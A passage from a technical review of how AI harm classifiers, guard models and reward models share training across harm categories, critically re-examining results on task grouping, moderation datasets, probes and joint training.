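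A cost model with a single score, such as the one in Safe RLHF, has no separate heads to compare. A developer could instead compare gradients from response pairs that differ in privacy with gradients from pairs that differ in violence. Even then, a batch average is a poor measure of the errors that matter most in training a language model. A shifted zero point, or a rare kind of privacy violation that the cost model misses, could leave the cosine similarity almost unchanged.

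## Choosing which harms should share a model

A developer who needs scores for several harms but can run only a few models has to decide which harms share a model. Researchers call this task grouping. They usually measure affinity, which is how much training on one task helps or hurts another, then look for the grouping with the highest total affinity. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from image tasks and general language tasks.

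Trying every grouping is rarely possible. There are 4,140 ways to divide eight harms into groups, and about 191 million ways to divide the 14 categories in BeaverTails. Even a developer who has settled on three models for the 14 harms has 788,970 ways to assign the harms to them. The same group appears in many of these divisions, so its model can be reused, but 14 harms still form 16,383 groups. At one GPU-hour per group, a single GPU would need almost two years to train all the models.

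### Training every candidate group

An exhaustive search is feasible with five tasks. Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, trained a network for each of the 31 groups that can be formed from five vision tasks, which included estimating depth, finding edges and determining which way each surface faces. They chose the combination of networks with the lowest total loss within a computing limit. A task could help train several networks, but for each task, the system used only the output of the network that performed it best.

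In the smaller network that Standley and colleagues tested, training with surface orientation improved edge detection by 12.3% compared with a half-size network trained on edges alone. Training with edge detection, however, made surface orientation 4.4% worse. They averaged the two changes into one affinity score of about 4%, the highest of all ten pairs, even though sharing had harmed one of the tasks.

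The affinities also depended on the size of the network and the amount of training data. When Standley and colleagues replaced the 4-million-parameter network with one of 16.5 million, the new pairwise effects barely correlated with the old ones (0.08). With the larger network and only 5% of the training data, the average benefit of pairing fell from 13.5% to 2.6%, and what remained came from a few large gains on edge detection. This contradicts the statistical argument, under which sharing should help most when labels are scarce.

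"Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?" tests two ways to reduce the computation needed to choose task groups. The first trains a model for every possible group, but only briefly. This cut computation by a factor of about 20, but the early losses had a correlation of only 0.49 with the final ones. The second trains models only on single tasks and pairs, then predicts a task's loss in a larger group by averaging its losses in the pairs. For 14 harms, this would take 105 models instead of 16,383. It chose groups nearly as good as those from the full search, but the test had only five tasks, so single tasks and pairs already made up about half of the possible groups.

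### A worked example with three harms

The numbers in this example are invented. Each entry is the change in a harm's accuracy, in percentage points over its single-task baseline, when the model also trains on another harm's labels:

| Extra labels | Effect on privacy | Effect on threats | Effect on harassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | – | +6 | 0 |
| Threats | −2 | – | +1 |
| Harassment | 0 | +2 | – |

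Training on privacy labels improves results on threats, perhaps because the backbone learns to recognise addresses. But results on privacy get worse with training on threat labels, perhaps because this shifts the backbone towards features for hostile wording, which many privacy violations lack. Averaging the two effects gives privacy and threats an affinity of +2, higher than the +1.5 for threats and harassment.

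With a budget of two models, the main options are:

| First model | Second model | Privacy | Threats | Harassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and threats | Harassment | −2 | +6 | 0 | +4 |
| Threats and harassment | Privacy | 0 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Privacy and harassment | Threats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Privacy and threats, used only for threats | Privacy and harassment | 0 | +6 | 0 | +6 |

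If each harm is assigned to only one model, pairing privacy with threats gives the highest total but makes privacy less accurate. A developer who sets a separate safety limit for each harm might prefer the arrangement that totals +3, because no harm loses accuracy. The last arrangement is better than both because it trains two models on the privacy labels and ignores the first model's privacy score, which improves accuracy on threats without reducing it on privacy. A developer who had kept only the averaged affinities would have no reason to try this arrangement.

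### Looking one training step ahead

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, estimate affinities from a single training run on all the tasks together. At regular intervals they take a trial step on the shared weights using only task $i$'s gradient, and check what it does to task $j$'s loss on the same batch. The affinity of $i$ onto $j$ is

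$$Z_{i\to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after a step on task } i)}{L_j(\text{before})}$$

If a step on privacy lowers the threat loss from 0.50 to 0.49, the affinity of privacy onto threats is 0.02. A negative affinity means the step raised the loss. Fifty and colleagues average these values over training and choose the groups with the highest total affinity onto the tasks each network will be used for.

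The measure has a direction, but less of one than the formula suggests. For a small step of size $\eta$,

$$Z_{i\to j} \approx \frac{\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j}{L_j}, \qquad Z_{j\to i} \approx \frac{\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j}{L_i}$$

The numerators are identical, so at any one step the two affinities usually have the same sign and differ in size only because the losses differ. Curvature can give them opposite signs, and so can averaging over training steps. Suppose $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$ is 0.02 early in training and −0.01 late, while task $i$'s loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and task $j$'s falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The average affinity of $i$ onto $j$ is then +0.0075, and that of $j$ onto $i$ is −0.03. The signs differ only because task $i$'s loss fell faster, which gives the late −0.01 more weight in the second average.

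Dividing by the loss also exaggerates effects on rare harms. The loss on a harm present in 1% of texts can start at about a twelfth of the loss on a harm present in half of them, and the same dot product then gives an affinity about 12 times as large.

The method still chose useful groups. On the same five vision tasks, its groups had a total test loss 10.0% lower than a single network for all five tasks, but only 1.5% lower than a separate network for each. It chose the groups 11.6 times faster than the method that trains every pair. Groups based on gradient cosines did equally well on those tasks but worse on nine face attributes. For seven of the nine attributes, the partner with the highest affinity was better than a random one. For one of the other two, the highest-affinity partner was the worst available, because all the affinities onto that attribute were nearly equal.

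Fifty and colleagues also trained all 511 groups of the face attributes under different settings. Doubling the learning rate changed which groups were best, and using those groups at the original learning rate lowered accuracy by 1.2% to 3.2%, depending on the number of groups. Affinities changed during training too. Near the start, every task seemed to help every other, so a developer who measured only then would see little reason to separate the tasks.

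For groups of three or more tasks, the method averages the pairwise affinities, which misses any effect that depends on the particular combination of tasks. For example, harassment labels might help with threats only when privacy labels don't already supply the same information. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, correct for this by training models on a small number of task groups and recording the actual gains. They fit a curve that converts average affinities into gains, then a second model that predicts the remaining error from which tasks are in the group. This predicted gains better than earlier methods on their benchmarks.

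### Estimating fine-tuning from the pretrained model

Fine-tuned language models often stay close to the model they started from, which makes a cheaper estimate possible. This is especially true of LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. If $\Delta$ is the change in the adapter's weights, the model's output for a text $x$ is approximately

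$$f(x;\theta_0 + \Delta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot \Delta$$

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets*, use this to predict the result of fine-tuning on any set of tasks:

1. Compute the output and its gradient for every training example, using the pretrained model.
2. Compress each gradient to 400 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients.
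3. For a chosen set of tasks, find the $\Delta$ that minimises the approximate loss on their examples. For yes/no labels this is logistic regression with the compressed gradients as inputs, and it takes seconds on an ordinary processor.
4. Apply that $\Delta$ to the model and measure its performance on each task's validation data.

The first step takes most of the computation, but the developer does it only once, however many sets of tasks follow. The affinity of task $j$ onto task $i$ is the average estimated performance on $i$ across the sets that contain both. An earlier version of the idea, in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity* (2024), took 1 to 5 GPU-hours in four tests, compared with 93 to 306 for Fifty and colleagues' method.

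Li and colleagues checked their estimates against real fine-tuning on 50 sets of three language tasks. The estimates used 105 times less computation and had a relative error below 5%. At an accuracy of 85%, a 5% error is about 4 points, which is more than many pairs of tasks gain or lose by sharing a model. For choosing groups, the correlation between the estimates and the true results matters more, and it was 0.6 at best.

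The new method's groups still worked well. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ten tasks, one shared adapter averaged 78.6% accuracy, Fifty and colleagues' method 88.1%, and the new method 88.6%. The new method also combines several adapters' outputs, which may account for some of its gain over a single adapter. Training one adapter on all the tasks and then fine-tuning a copy for each reached 89.4% but used nearly twice as much computation.

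The approximation could fail for harm predictors in several ways. Long training or a high learning rate can move the weights too far from the pretrained model. The method also treats the gradients as fixed, so it misses cases in which one harm's labels teach the backbone a new feature that another harm's training then builds on. Finally, if a newly added head's weights start at zero, the gradient of the score with respect to the backbone is also zero, and the estimate describes separate heads on a frozen backbone, where harms can't affect one another. To avoid this, the developer would have to train the heads before computing the gradients.

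### Directed transfer maps

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, measured affinities by fine-tuning language models. They used GPT-5-mini to turn 110 neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, including definitions, critiques of a study's methods and "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. Each run trained a model on 6,000 examples, divided equally among a few of the types, and tested it on a target type it hadn't trained on. They estimated how much each type helps or hurts each target by fitting a regression to the results from dozens of such mixtures, with the effects of the types in a mixture added together. They call the table of these estimates a transfer map.

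For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the effect of one question type on another clearly differed from the reverse effect in 14 of the 28 pairs, and in three of them the two effects had opposite signs. Using definitions in place of an average question type raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 5.3 points, whereas using multi-hop questions in the same way lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.2 points.

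Siboni and Rostami then used the map to choose mixtures, and recorded its predictions before training on them. Training on all seven other types gave 22% accuracy on multi-hop questions, while the mixture chosen from the map gave 34%. Most of the gain came from leaving out critiques, the type that lowered accuracy most. Across eight tests, the predicted changes were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a prediction of no change. Choosing the types whose text most resembled the target's worked less well, because a type can resemble the target and still lower accuracy on it.

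Mixtures chosen using the 32-billion-parameter model's map beat training on everything in 11 of 12 tests on four smaller models, by an average of 4.4 points. The map for a Mistral model had a correlation of 0.88 with Qwen3's. The map from a second corpus, of abstracts about cancer immunotherapy, matched the two neuroscience maps less closely, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.55. The weaker match may partly reflect noise, because this corpus also had shorter documents, less training material and about a tenth as many test questions.

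Patterns of transfer between tasks don't always seem to be stable across model sizes. Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuned models of three sizes on each of 13 visual tasks and tested them on the others. Positive transfer grew with model size, but negative transfer showed no consistent trend. In Standley and colleagues' much smaller vision networks, the effects between pairs of tasks changed almost completely with size.

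Some recent methods still use affinities without a direction. In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) measure how well models trained on single tasks predict each other's data, and average the two directions. They use these affinities among 309 tasks to compute one training mixture that favours tasks related to many others and avoids near-duplicates. This mixture outperformed simpler ones on three families of language model. The method suits a developer who wants broad coverage, but an averaged affinity can't show that threat labels hurt privacy predictions while privacy labels help with threats.

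### Groups built from probes

Wu (2026), in *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping*, found a much less encouraging result. Wu used seven sources of problems, five from mathematics and two from programming, and a limit of four LoRA adapters on a 2-billion-parameter model. Wu measured affinities with transfer probes, training a fresh adapter on each source and testing it on 80 problems from every source.

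Wu compared three ways of assigning the sources to adapters. The first followed the subject labels, giving calculus, algebra, statistics and programming an adapter each. The second maximised the accuracy predicted from the probes. The third, an uninformed default, gave every adapter the same mixture and then used only one of them for everything. All three used the same total amount of data from each source.

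The groups based on labels averaged 50.4% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for the groups based on probes and 47.8% for the default. The probe groups were 2.43 points below the label groups (95% interval 1.14 to 3.84). They were also indistinguishable from the default, even though the adapter that answered each source's problems had been trained on about 7 of that source's 8 blocks of new data, compared with 2 under the default.

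The shortfall is weaker evidence against the probes than it appears. About 40% of the gap comes from the two programming sources, which both the label groups and the probe groups put together on a separate adapter, so different groupings can't explain that part. Wu also trained each arrangement only once, and the interval covers variation in test problems and sampled answers but not between training runs.

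These results are compatible with Siboni and Rostami's for several reasons:

- Siboni and Rostami measured effects in mixtures and then used them to choose other mixtures with the same starting model, budget and scoring. Wu measured single sources from a fresh adapter and then trained combinations from a later state, with less data per source and different test problems.
- The effects differed in size. Critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by almost 10 points, whereas Wu's probes originally predicted a gain of less than 1 point over the label groups.
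- Wu's probes were noisy. After correction for the number of comparisons, no effect of one source on another was significant in both rounds of probing. Choosing the arrangement with the highest predicted score tends to select overestimates.
- The comparisons differed. Siboni and Rostami's mixtures beat training on everything, but they didn't test groups based on a subject taxonomy. They also chose the best helpers for one target at a time, and accuracy on the other tasks fell by 2.4 points on average. Wu had to find an adapter for every source.

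Measured affinities can therefore improve the choice of training data when the effects are large and the measurement closely matches the final training. Neither study shows that they work better than a sensible set of human-defined categories.

### From policy categories to shared models

The closest evidence on harms comes from hate speech. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, trained one 4-billion-parameter language model on 36 English datasets combined. It beat models trained on the individual datasets on 14 of 17 test tasks, with an average score of 70.3 compared with 68.0. The gains were 6.2 and 9.1 points on the two tasks of a misogyny dataset with about 4,000 training examples, but 0.5 points on a toxicity dataset with about 160,000.

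That pattern fits the argument that sharing helps most when labels are scarce. But many of the added datasets have labels for nearly the same harm, so some of the gain may come from having more examples of it. Edman and colleagues compared complete sharing with complete separation and tested no groupings in between. Their result supports sharing among closely related kinds of abuse, but it provides little evidence about whether threats should share a model with privacy violations.

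None of these studies measured affinities between harm categories, so advice on grouping them is inferred from other tasks. Policy categories are a reasonable place to start because they require no extra work and, in Wu's experiment, labels did better than probes. But people write policies to say what is forbidden, and two rules in different parts of a policy may depend on the same features, as the rules on threats and privacy do in a swatting chat. Among the vision tasks, depth and surface orientation didn't train especially well together, although both describe three-dimensional shape.

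A developer could first compare the policy groups with one shared model and with single-task baselines, then measure affinities for the few pairs where a rare harm might gain or lose most. For each pair, the developer should report the effect on each harm separately and repeat the training several times to show how much the results vary by chance. Small test sets make these effects hard to measure. If a predictor catches 80% of the 80 privacy violations in a test set, the standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, so an apparent gain of 3 points could easily be noise. The developer should also evaluate the chosen groups on new data.

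The choice of which harms share a model may also need revisiting when the data change, as they did between rounds of Safe RLHF. If threats were mostly crude insults in the first round but polite messages containing an address in later rounds, privacy labels could help detect threats much more than the original measurements suggested.

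## Results from classifiers of several kinds of harm

OpenAI's moderation model, from 2022, is an early example of a single network that scores real-world text for several harms. Its eight outputs cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus three severe subcategories: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens violence, and graphic violence. Each output has its own head, with one hidden layer of 256 units. Markov and colleagues found that separate heads caused less interference than one joint output layer, but they give no figures for the difference.

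### Rare harms and outside data

Some harms are so rare that examples are hard to find. Among sampled user prompts, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. A team that labelled prompts at random would have to read about 590,000 of them to find 100 hateful threats. Markov and colleagues instead used the current model to select texts that scored high or that it was uncertain about, along with a random share. In one test, this raised the proportion of hateful threats among the selected texts from 0.03% to 0.67%. The method depends on the features in the model's backbone. If they don't capture a kind of threat, texts containing it get low scores and few of them reach the annotators.

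The team began with about 90,000 texts from public sources, then added 69,000 synthetic examples and finally 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic. The table gives scores on that traffic, averaged over three training runs. Each score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. The last column shows the results with an added training step that pushes the backbone to give public texts and OpenAI's texts similar features.

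| Category | Public data | Plus synthetic | Plus own traffic | Own traffic, matched features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
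| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 | 0.533 |

Public data gave Markov and colleagues a usable first model for some categories and a nearly useless one for self-harm. They warn that academic data can make a model worse once a developer has enough well-labelled examples of the right kind. The one-number example of pooling gives the same result. But all three of their training sets include the public data, so comparing them doesn't isolate this effect.

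The matching step shows more directly how changing the shared features affects each category. An extra head is trained to distinguish public texts from OpenAI's own, while the backbone learns features that make this difficult. With public labels alone, the step improved scores in all eight categories, and self-harm rose from 0.063 to 0.281. With labels from OpenAI's traffic added, the step improved five categories but lowered the scores for sexual content, hate and violence. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model found no representation that worked very well for both kinds of text. The step apparently helped heads that had few labels and hurt heads that had plenty, though the drops of 0.004 and 0.007 could easily be chance.

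The synthetic examples also had uneven effects. Markov and colleagues describe them as template sentences meant to correct mistaken hate scores, yet scores rose for seven of the eight categories. The largest gain was for sexual content involving minors, while graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. These changes could reflect positive and negative transfer through the backbone. A simpler explanation could be that the synthetic examples carried useful labels for other categories.

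### Three judgements about one exchange

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares a multi-task model with single-task models, which Markov and colleagues did not do. The 7-billion-parameter multi-task model reads a user's prompt and a chatbot's response, then answers in words whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the chatbot refused. Rao, Han and colleagues also trained a separate model for each question. The scores below are F1, which combines precision with the share of positive cases caught.

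| Question | Test | Separate models | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | Public benchmarks | 86.0 | 86.1 |
| Harmful prompt | WildGuardTest | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| Harmful response | Public benchmarks | 76.4 | 82.4 |
| Harmful response | WildGuardTest | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Refusal | XSTest responses | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| Refusal | WildGuardTest | 87.3 | 88.6 |

Rao and colleagues mention one exception to the joint model's lead, refusals on XSTest, but the separate model is also 0.3 points ahead across all the prompts in WildGuardTest, their own test set. Most of the differences are small. WildGuardTest has about 1,700 items, so an accuracy near 89% has a standard error of about 0.75 points. Leaving real users' prompts out of the training data raised the joint model's score for harmful responses on this test by 1.1 points, more than joint training did.

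The 6-point gain for harmful responses on public benchmarks is harder to dismiss, and another experiment by Rao and colleagues points to a possible source. The training data include about 9,500 prompts that people wrote for earlier safety datasets. These prompts have no responses, so a model trained only to judge responses can't use them. When Rao and colleagues removed them, the joint model's score for harmful responses fell from 82.4 to 76.4, the same as the separate model's. The exact match is presumably a coincidence, but the drop suggests that training on labels for prompts helped the model judge responses. The joint model also trained on more texts, and the experiment can't separate that benefit from the benefit of the labels.

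The model makes three related judgements about each exchange: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. A harmful response usually follows a harmful prompt, and a refusal is usually harmless, although a model could wrongly treat refusal wording as proof of safety. The data span 13 kinds of risk, but the model doesn't give a separate answer for each, so we can't tell from this experiment whether privacy labels help it recognise threats.

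### Hate speech, sexism and toxic language

Research on abusive language comes closer, although its categories overlap heavily. Yuan and Rizoiu (2022), in *Detect Hate Speech in Unseen Domains using Multi-Task Learning*, trained one BERT model, a small text encoder, on several hate-speech datasets with a separate head for each. They held out each of nine datasets in turn and tested the shared model on it. On seven of the nine, the shared model did better than every model trained on just one of the other datasets.

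More data could explain much of this, because the shared model was trained on eight datasets and each of the others on one. On posts from Reddit, the shared model's macro F1 was 0.846, and a model trained only on posts from the social network Gab reached 0.838. The same researchers had collected the Reddit and Gab datasets in a similar way, so training on one closely related dataset worked nearly as well as training on all eight. On a set of tweets with narrow labels for racism and sexism, the shared model scored 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the best single-dataset model, apparently because it had learned too broad a concept of hate for those labels.

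Yuan and Rizoiu also kept a target dataset's own training labels and added other datasets one at a time, which comes closer to testing transfer. Scores generally rose, and most of the improvement came from the first five additions. Yuan and Rizoiu suggest that the later datasets mostly repeated information from the earlier ones. In 18 comparisons with scores that seven earlier papers reported on the same datasets, the shared model scored higher in 12, tied in one and scored lower in five. The earlier models also differed from it in design, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of sharing.

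Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness*, compared single-task and shared models on Spanish texts labelled for sexism, toxic language or hate speech. They trained shared models on pairs of tasks and on all three. They tested the models first by cross-validation, using each fifth of the data in turn as the test set, and then on each dataset's official test set.

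| Task and measure | Cross-validation, single | Cross-validation, shared | Official test, single | Official test, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, accuracy | 0.789 | 0.788–0.799 | 0.790 | 0.775–0.785 |
| Toxic language, F1 | 0.640 | 0.628–0.634 | 0.620 | 0.593–0.639 |
| Hate speech, macro F1 | 0.846 | 0.841–0.843 | 0.764 | 0.773–0.778 |

Ordinary sharing probably made little difference in the experiments by Magnossão de Paula and colleagues. They conclude that it nearly always caused negative transfer in cross-validation, but the results are too close to support that, since the 95% intervals for the shared and single-task models overlap in every comparison. The direction of the effect also changes between evaluations. Sharing appears to hurt hate speech detection in cross-validation and help it on the official test, and the reverse is largely true for sexism detection.

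The proposed remedy is to give the network the task's identity, either by adding the task's name to the text or through an extra block before the heads. The network can then compute different features from the same text for each task, so the tasks no longer have to agree on one set. On the official tests, this raised the score for sexism detection to as much as 0.809 and the score for hate speech detection to 0.790. In cross-validation, the hate speech score rose to between 0.980 and 0.992. Because the official test score was so much lower, these near-perfect scores look more like the result of a flaw in the cross-validation than evidence that the remedy cures interference.

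The benefit of sharing may also depend on how fine the categories are. *LCT-1 at SemEval-2023 Task 10* (Chernyshev, Garanina and colleagues, 2023) describes an entry to a competition with three levels of labels: whether a message is sexist, which of four kinds of sexism it contains, and which of 11 finer kinds. The paper reports that multi-task training did about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on the yes/no question, better on the four kinds and worse on the 11. The table compares models that started from the same pretrained weights, using macro F1 on the competition's development and test sets.

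| Number of labels | Development, target task only | Development, multi-task | Test, target task only | Test, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.852–0.855 | 0.853 | 0.845–0.859 |
| 4 | 0.666 | 0.711–0.724 | 0.636 | 0.628–0.658 |
| 11 | 0.520 | 0.452–0.489 | 0.476 | 0.452–0.485 |

The pattern is clear on the development set but almost disappears on the test set, where the target-only score lies inside the multi-task range at every level. The development comparison for the 11 categories is also biased, because Chernyshev and colleagues chose the pretrained weights for that task based on an exceptionally high development score from ordinary fine-tuning. They also warn that rankings change between the two sets. Only 3,398 of their 14,000 messages are sexist, so the rarer categories have few examples for training or testing.

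However, a real difference between four and 11 categories would not be surprising. Each of the 11 kinds belongs to one of the four, so the fine label determines the coarse one. When a message has both labels, only the fine label adds information for the other task. The same would hold for a harm predictor with one head for privacy violations in general and another for disclosed addresses.

### Guard models from 2025 and 2026

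A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether prompts or responses are safe. In *STAND-Guard*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a single 7-billion-parameter guard model on many kinds of harm at once. They turned the 14 BeaverTails categories into separate yes/no questions, added data from PKU-SafeRLHF and a private collection, and had the model answer each question using a written guideline. They then repeated the training without the data on hate speech and offensive language.

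Including those data raised the average F1 over 19 tasks from 0.647 to 0.680. Part of the gain came from the two hate tasks, which rose by about 0.10 each. The other 17 tasks gained about 0.025 on average; 12 rose and five fell. BeaverTails self-harm rose from 0.667 to 0.727, and drugs and weapons from 0.698 to 0.746. Child abuse fell from 0.857 to 0.815, and the other four drops were below 0.01. Wang and colleagues write that the full model matched or beat the partial ones on every task, but the child-abuse result contradicts this.

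Transfer also occurred in the other direction. When fine-tuned without any hate data, the model scored 0.571 on the BeaverTails hate category, up from 0.254 before fine-tuning. Some of that improvement may come from learning the question format rather than anything about harm. The experiment has no single-task baselines, so it shows what one kind of data contributed to a shared model, but not whether a separate child-abuse model would have done even better.

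On datasets the model had not trained on, fine-tuning raised the average F1 from 0.400 to 0.577. F1 for threats fell from 0.454 to 0.163 in one collection of online comments but rose from 0.006 to 0.300 in another, so a category's name is evidently a poor guide to whether training on other harms will help a model detect it.

Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, found that related data helped even when they made up most of the training set. They had a few thousand labelled examples for recognising dangerous actions by AI agents, and added conversations labelled for whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. Performance on the agent task was still improving when the added data outnumbered the original examples by 14 to 1. Such an imbalance could hurt performance on the smaller task in a model with one score for everything,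 but here each example came with its own question, so the model could keep the two tasks apart.

A model trained only to judge whether a conversation concerned a cyberattack also began to answer yes for chemical harms and misinformation. Martin and Roger call this overflowing, meaning that the model learns a broader rule than the one in the question. Later training on general instructions largely corrected it. A separate cyberattack head could make the same mistake if all its harmless examples were ordinary conversations, because "harmful in any way" would then fit the labels as well as "cyberattack" does.

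Average scores would hardly reveal such problems. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark built from platforms' own safety policies, guard models had an average F1 of 0.715 on Instagram's hate-speech category and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. Datasets can also lack the labels needed to detect these problems. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes small guard models that can assign several categories to one text, but in the larger of its two training collections, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe labels include two categories, and its test set has none. Without texts like the Alder Road message that carry both labels, a developer can't tell whether a predictor recognises both harms or just picks the more obvious one.

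Some recent papers combine category scores without testing joint training. *GLiGuard* (2026) compares a plain safety verdict with a rule that also marks a response unsafe whenever the harm-category output flags a harm. The rule raised F1 by 2.1 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 0.4 to 0.9 points on three others, leaving the average unchanged. Both methods used the same model, so the comparison measures only the effect of the decision rule. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) puts a separate head for each area of risk on a frozen backbone, so the head its developers later added for general content safety could not affect the others.

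### Do 55 harms share one direction?

Researchers have also looked for shared representations inside language models. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a head on frozen features, for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe's weights form a direction in feature space. In every layer but one of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors.

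To see how strong that result is, suppose all the directions have length 1 and every pair has the same cosine $\rho$. The largest share that one direction can account for is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

With $n = 55$, a share of 95% requires a cosine of about 0.95. By this measure, the probes for scams and weapons are nearly identical.

The design of the experiment could produce much of this similarity. Each probe learned from ten harmful prompts of its own kind and ten harmless prompts from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions that served as the baseline for all the probes. A simple probe points roughly from the average harmless text to the average harmful one:

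$$w_k \approx m_k - m_0$$

The same $m_0$ appears in all 55 directions. If the harmful and harmless prompts were drawn from the same distribution, each direction would contain the sampling error in its own $m_k$ and the shared error in $m_0$. With ten prompts on each side, the two errors would be equally large on average, so in a space with thousands of dimensions any two directions would have a cosine near 0.5. One direction would then account for about 51% of the total, compared with about 2% if each probe used a fresh set of harmless prompts.

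Explaining the remaining gap between 51% and 95% requires a consistent difference between the harmful prompts and the Alpaca prompts, about four times as large as the sampling error in one average. That difference could be harmfulness, but it could also be topic, length or phrasing, because the two sets of prompts come from different datasets.

Several of Shah and colleagues' other results suggest that the probes learned more than harm, or something else:

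- Accuracy was about 0.90 on held-out data from the same datasets. On harmful requests from another benchmark and harmless school mathematics problems, it averaged 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50.
- When they grouped the directions by similarity, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance.
- The ten words that scored highest for weapons in one layer and for data theft in another had nine in common, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".
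- After they removed each probe's direction from the features, new probes still reached an accuracy of about 0.87. One direction per harm therefore did not hold everything that separated the two sets of prompts.

Shah and colleagues also shifted the Llama model's features away from the common direction. The share of safe responses to a set of harmful requests rose from 0.89 to as high as 1.00, and the success rate of an automated attack fell from 0.94 to 0.50. In a Qwen model, the same attack succeeded every time with or without the shift. The direction probably has some connection with harm or refusal in Llama, but its effect on behaviour doesn't show that all 55 harms have the same representation.

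A better test would match each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same subject and in the same form, and use different harmless prompts for each harm. It would also help to train probes to separate one harm from another. A predictor with a threat head and a privacy head needs to distinguish threats from privacy harms, and comparing each harm only with harmless prompts doesn't test whether it can.

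### From common features to better heads

Stronger evidence of sharing comes from research on how language models produce harmful text. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that parameters linked to harmful output in one category also contribute to it in others. For example, disabling those linked to malware also reduced hate speech. Two harm categories shared many such parameters, while a harm category and a set of trivia questions shared almost none.

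However, recognising harm, as a harm predictor does, appears to be a different ability from producing it. Orgad and colleagues found that models which had lost much of their capacity to write harmful responses could still detect harmful requests and explain the danger. The parameters linked to writing, refusing, explaining and detecting were largely separate. This pattern was much clearer in models with safety training than in the same models before that training. Part of the overlap between harm categories may therefore come from training the model to refuse all of them, and a predictor built on a model without that training might lack that part.

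Even if recognition relies on common features, joint training may not help. If the pretrained backbone already detects hostility well, a threat predictor trained alone can use that feature from the start, and harassment labels add little. Finding the feature in the pretrained model with a probe is, if anything, evidence that joint training will help less.

A shared feature can also cause interference, because the heads' gradients can conflict on a text that has one harm without the other. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models' behaviour. Training against one kind of pressure helped with others that needed the same correction. But training a model to stay calm and keep engaging after rejection could make it worse at refusing dangerous requests.

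A general harm feature also doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm. For example, a threat head might rely only on a feature that catches 90% of harmful texts of every kind and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a test set of 50 threats and 950 harmless texts, the head would flag 45 threats and about 48 harmless texts, so nearly half of its warnings would be right. If 450 of the harmless texts were replaced with other kinds of harm, which is closer to the mix in a dataset like BeaverTails, the head would still flag 45 threats, but it would also flag 405 other harmful texts and 25 harmless ones. Fewer than one in ten of its warnings would then concern a threat. To do better, the head would need features that separate threats from other harms.

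## Helpfulness and safety in one reward model

Helpfulness and safety often require opposite verdicts on the same text. Two kinds of harm rarely do, though they may compete for features. For example, a message can be both a threat and a privacy violation, and a good harm predictor gives it a high score for each. But suppose a user asks a chatbot, "My ex has moved to Alder Road. What number is it?" If one response gives the number and another refuses, an annotator judging helpfulness prefers the first, and one judging safety prefers the second.

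When helpfulness and safety rank two responses differently, a reward model with a single score can't match both rankings, however much training data it has. On many prompts the two don't conflict. If a user asks for a bakery's phone number, for example, refusing is less helpful than answering and no safer. A single score can rank answers above refusals for requests like this and below them for dangerous ones, provided the backbone can distinguish the two kinds of request.

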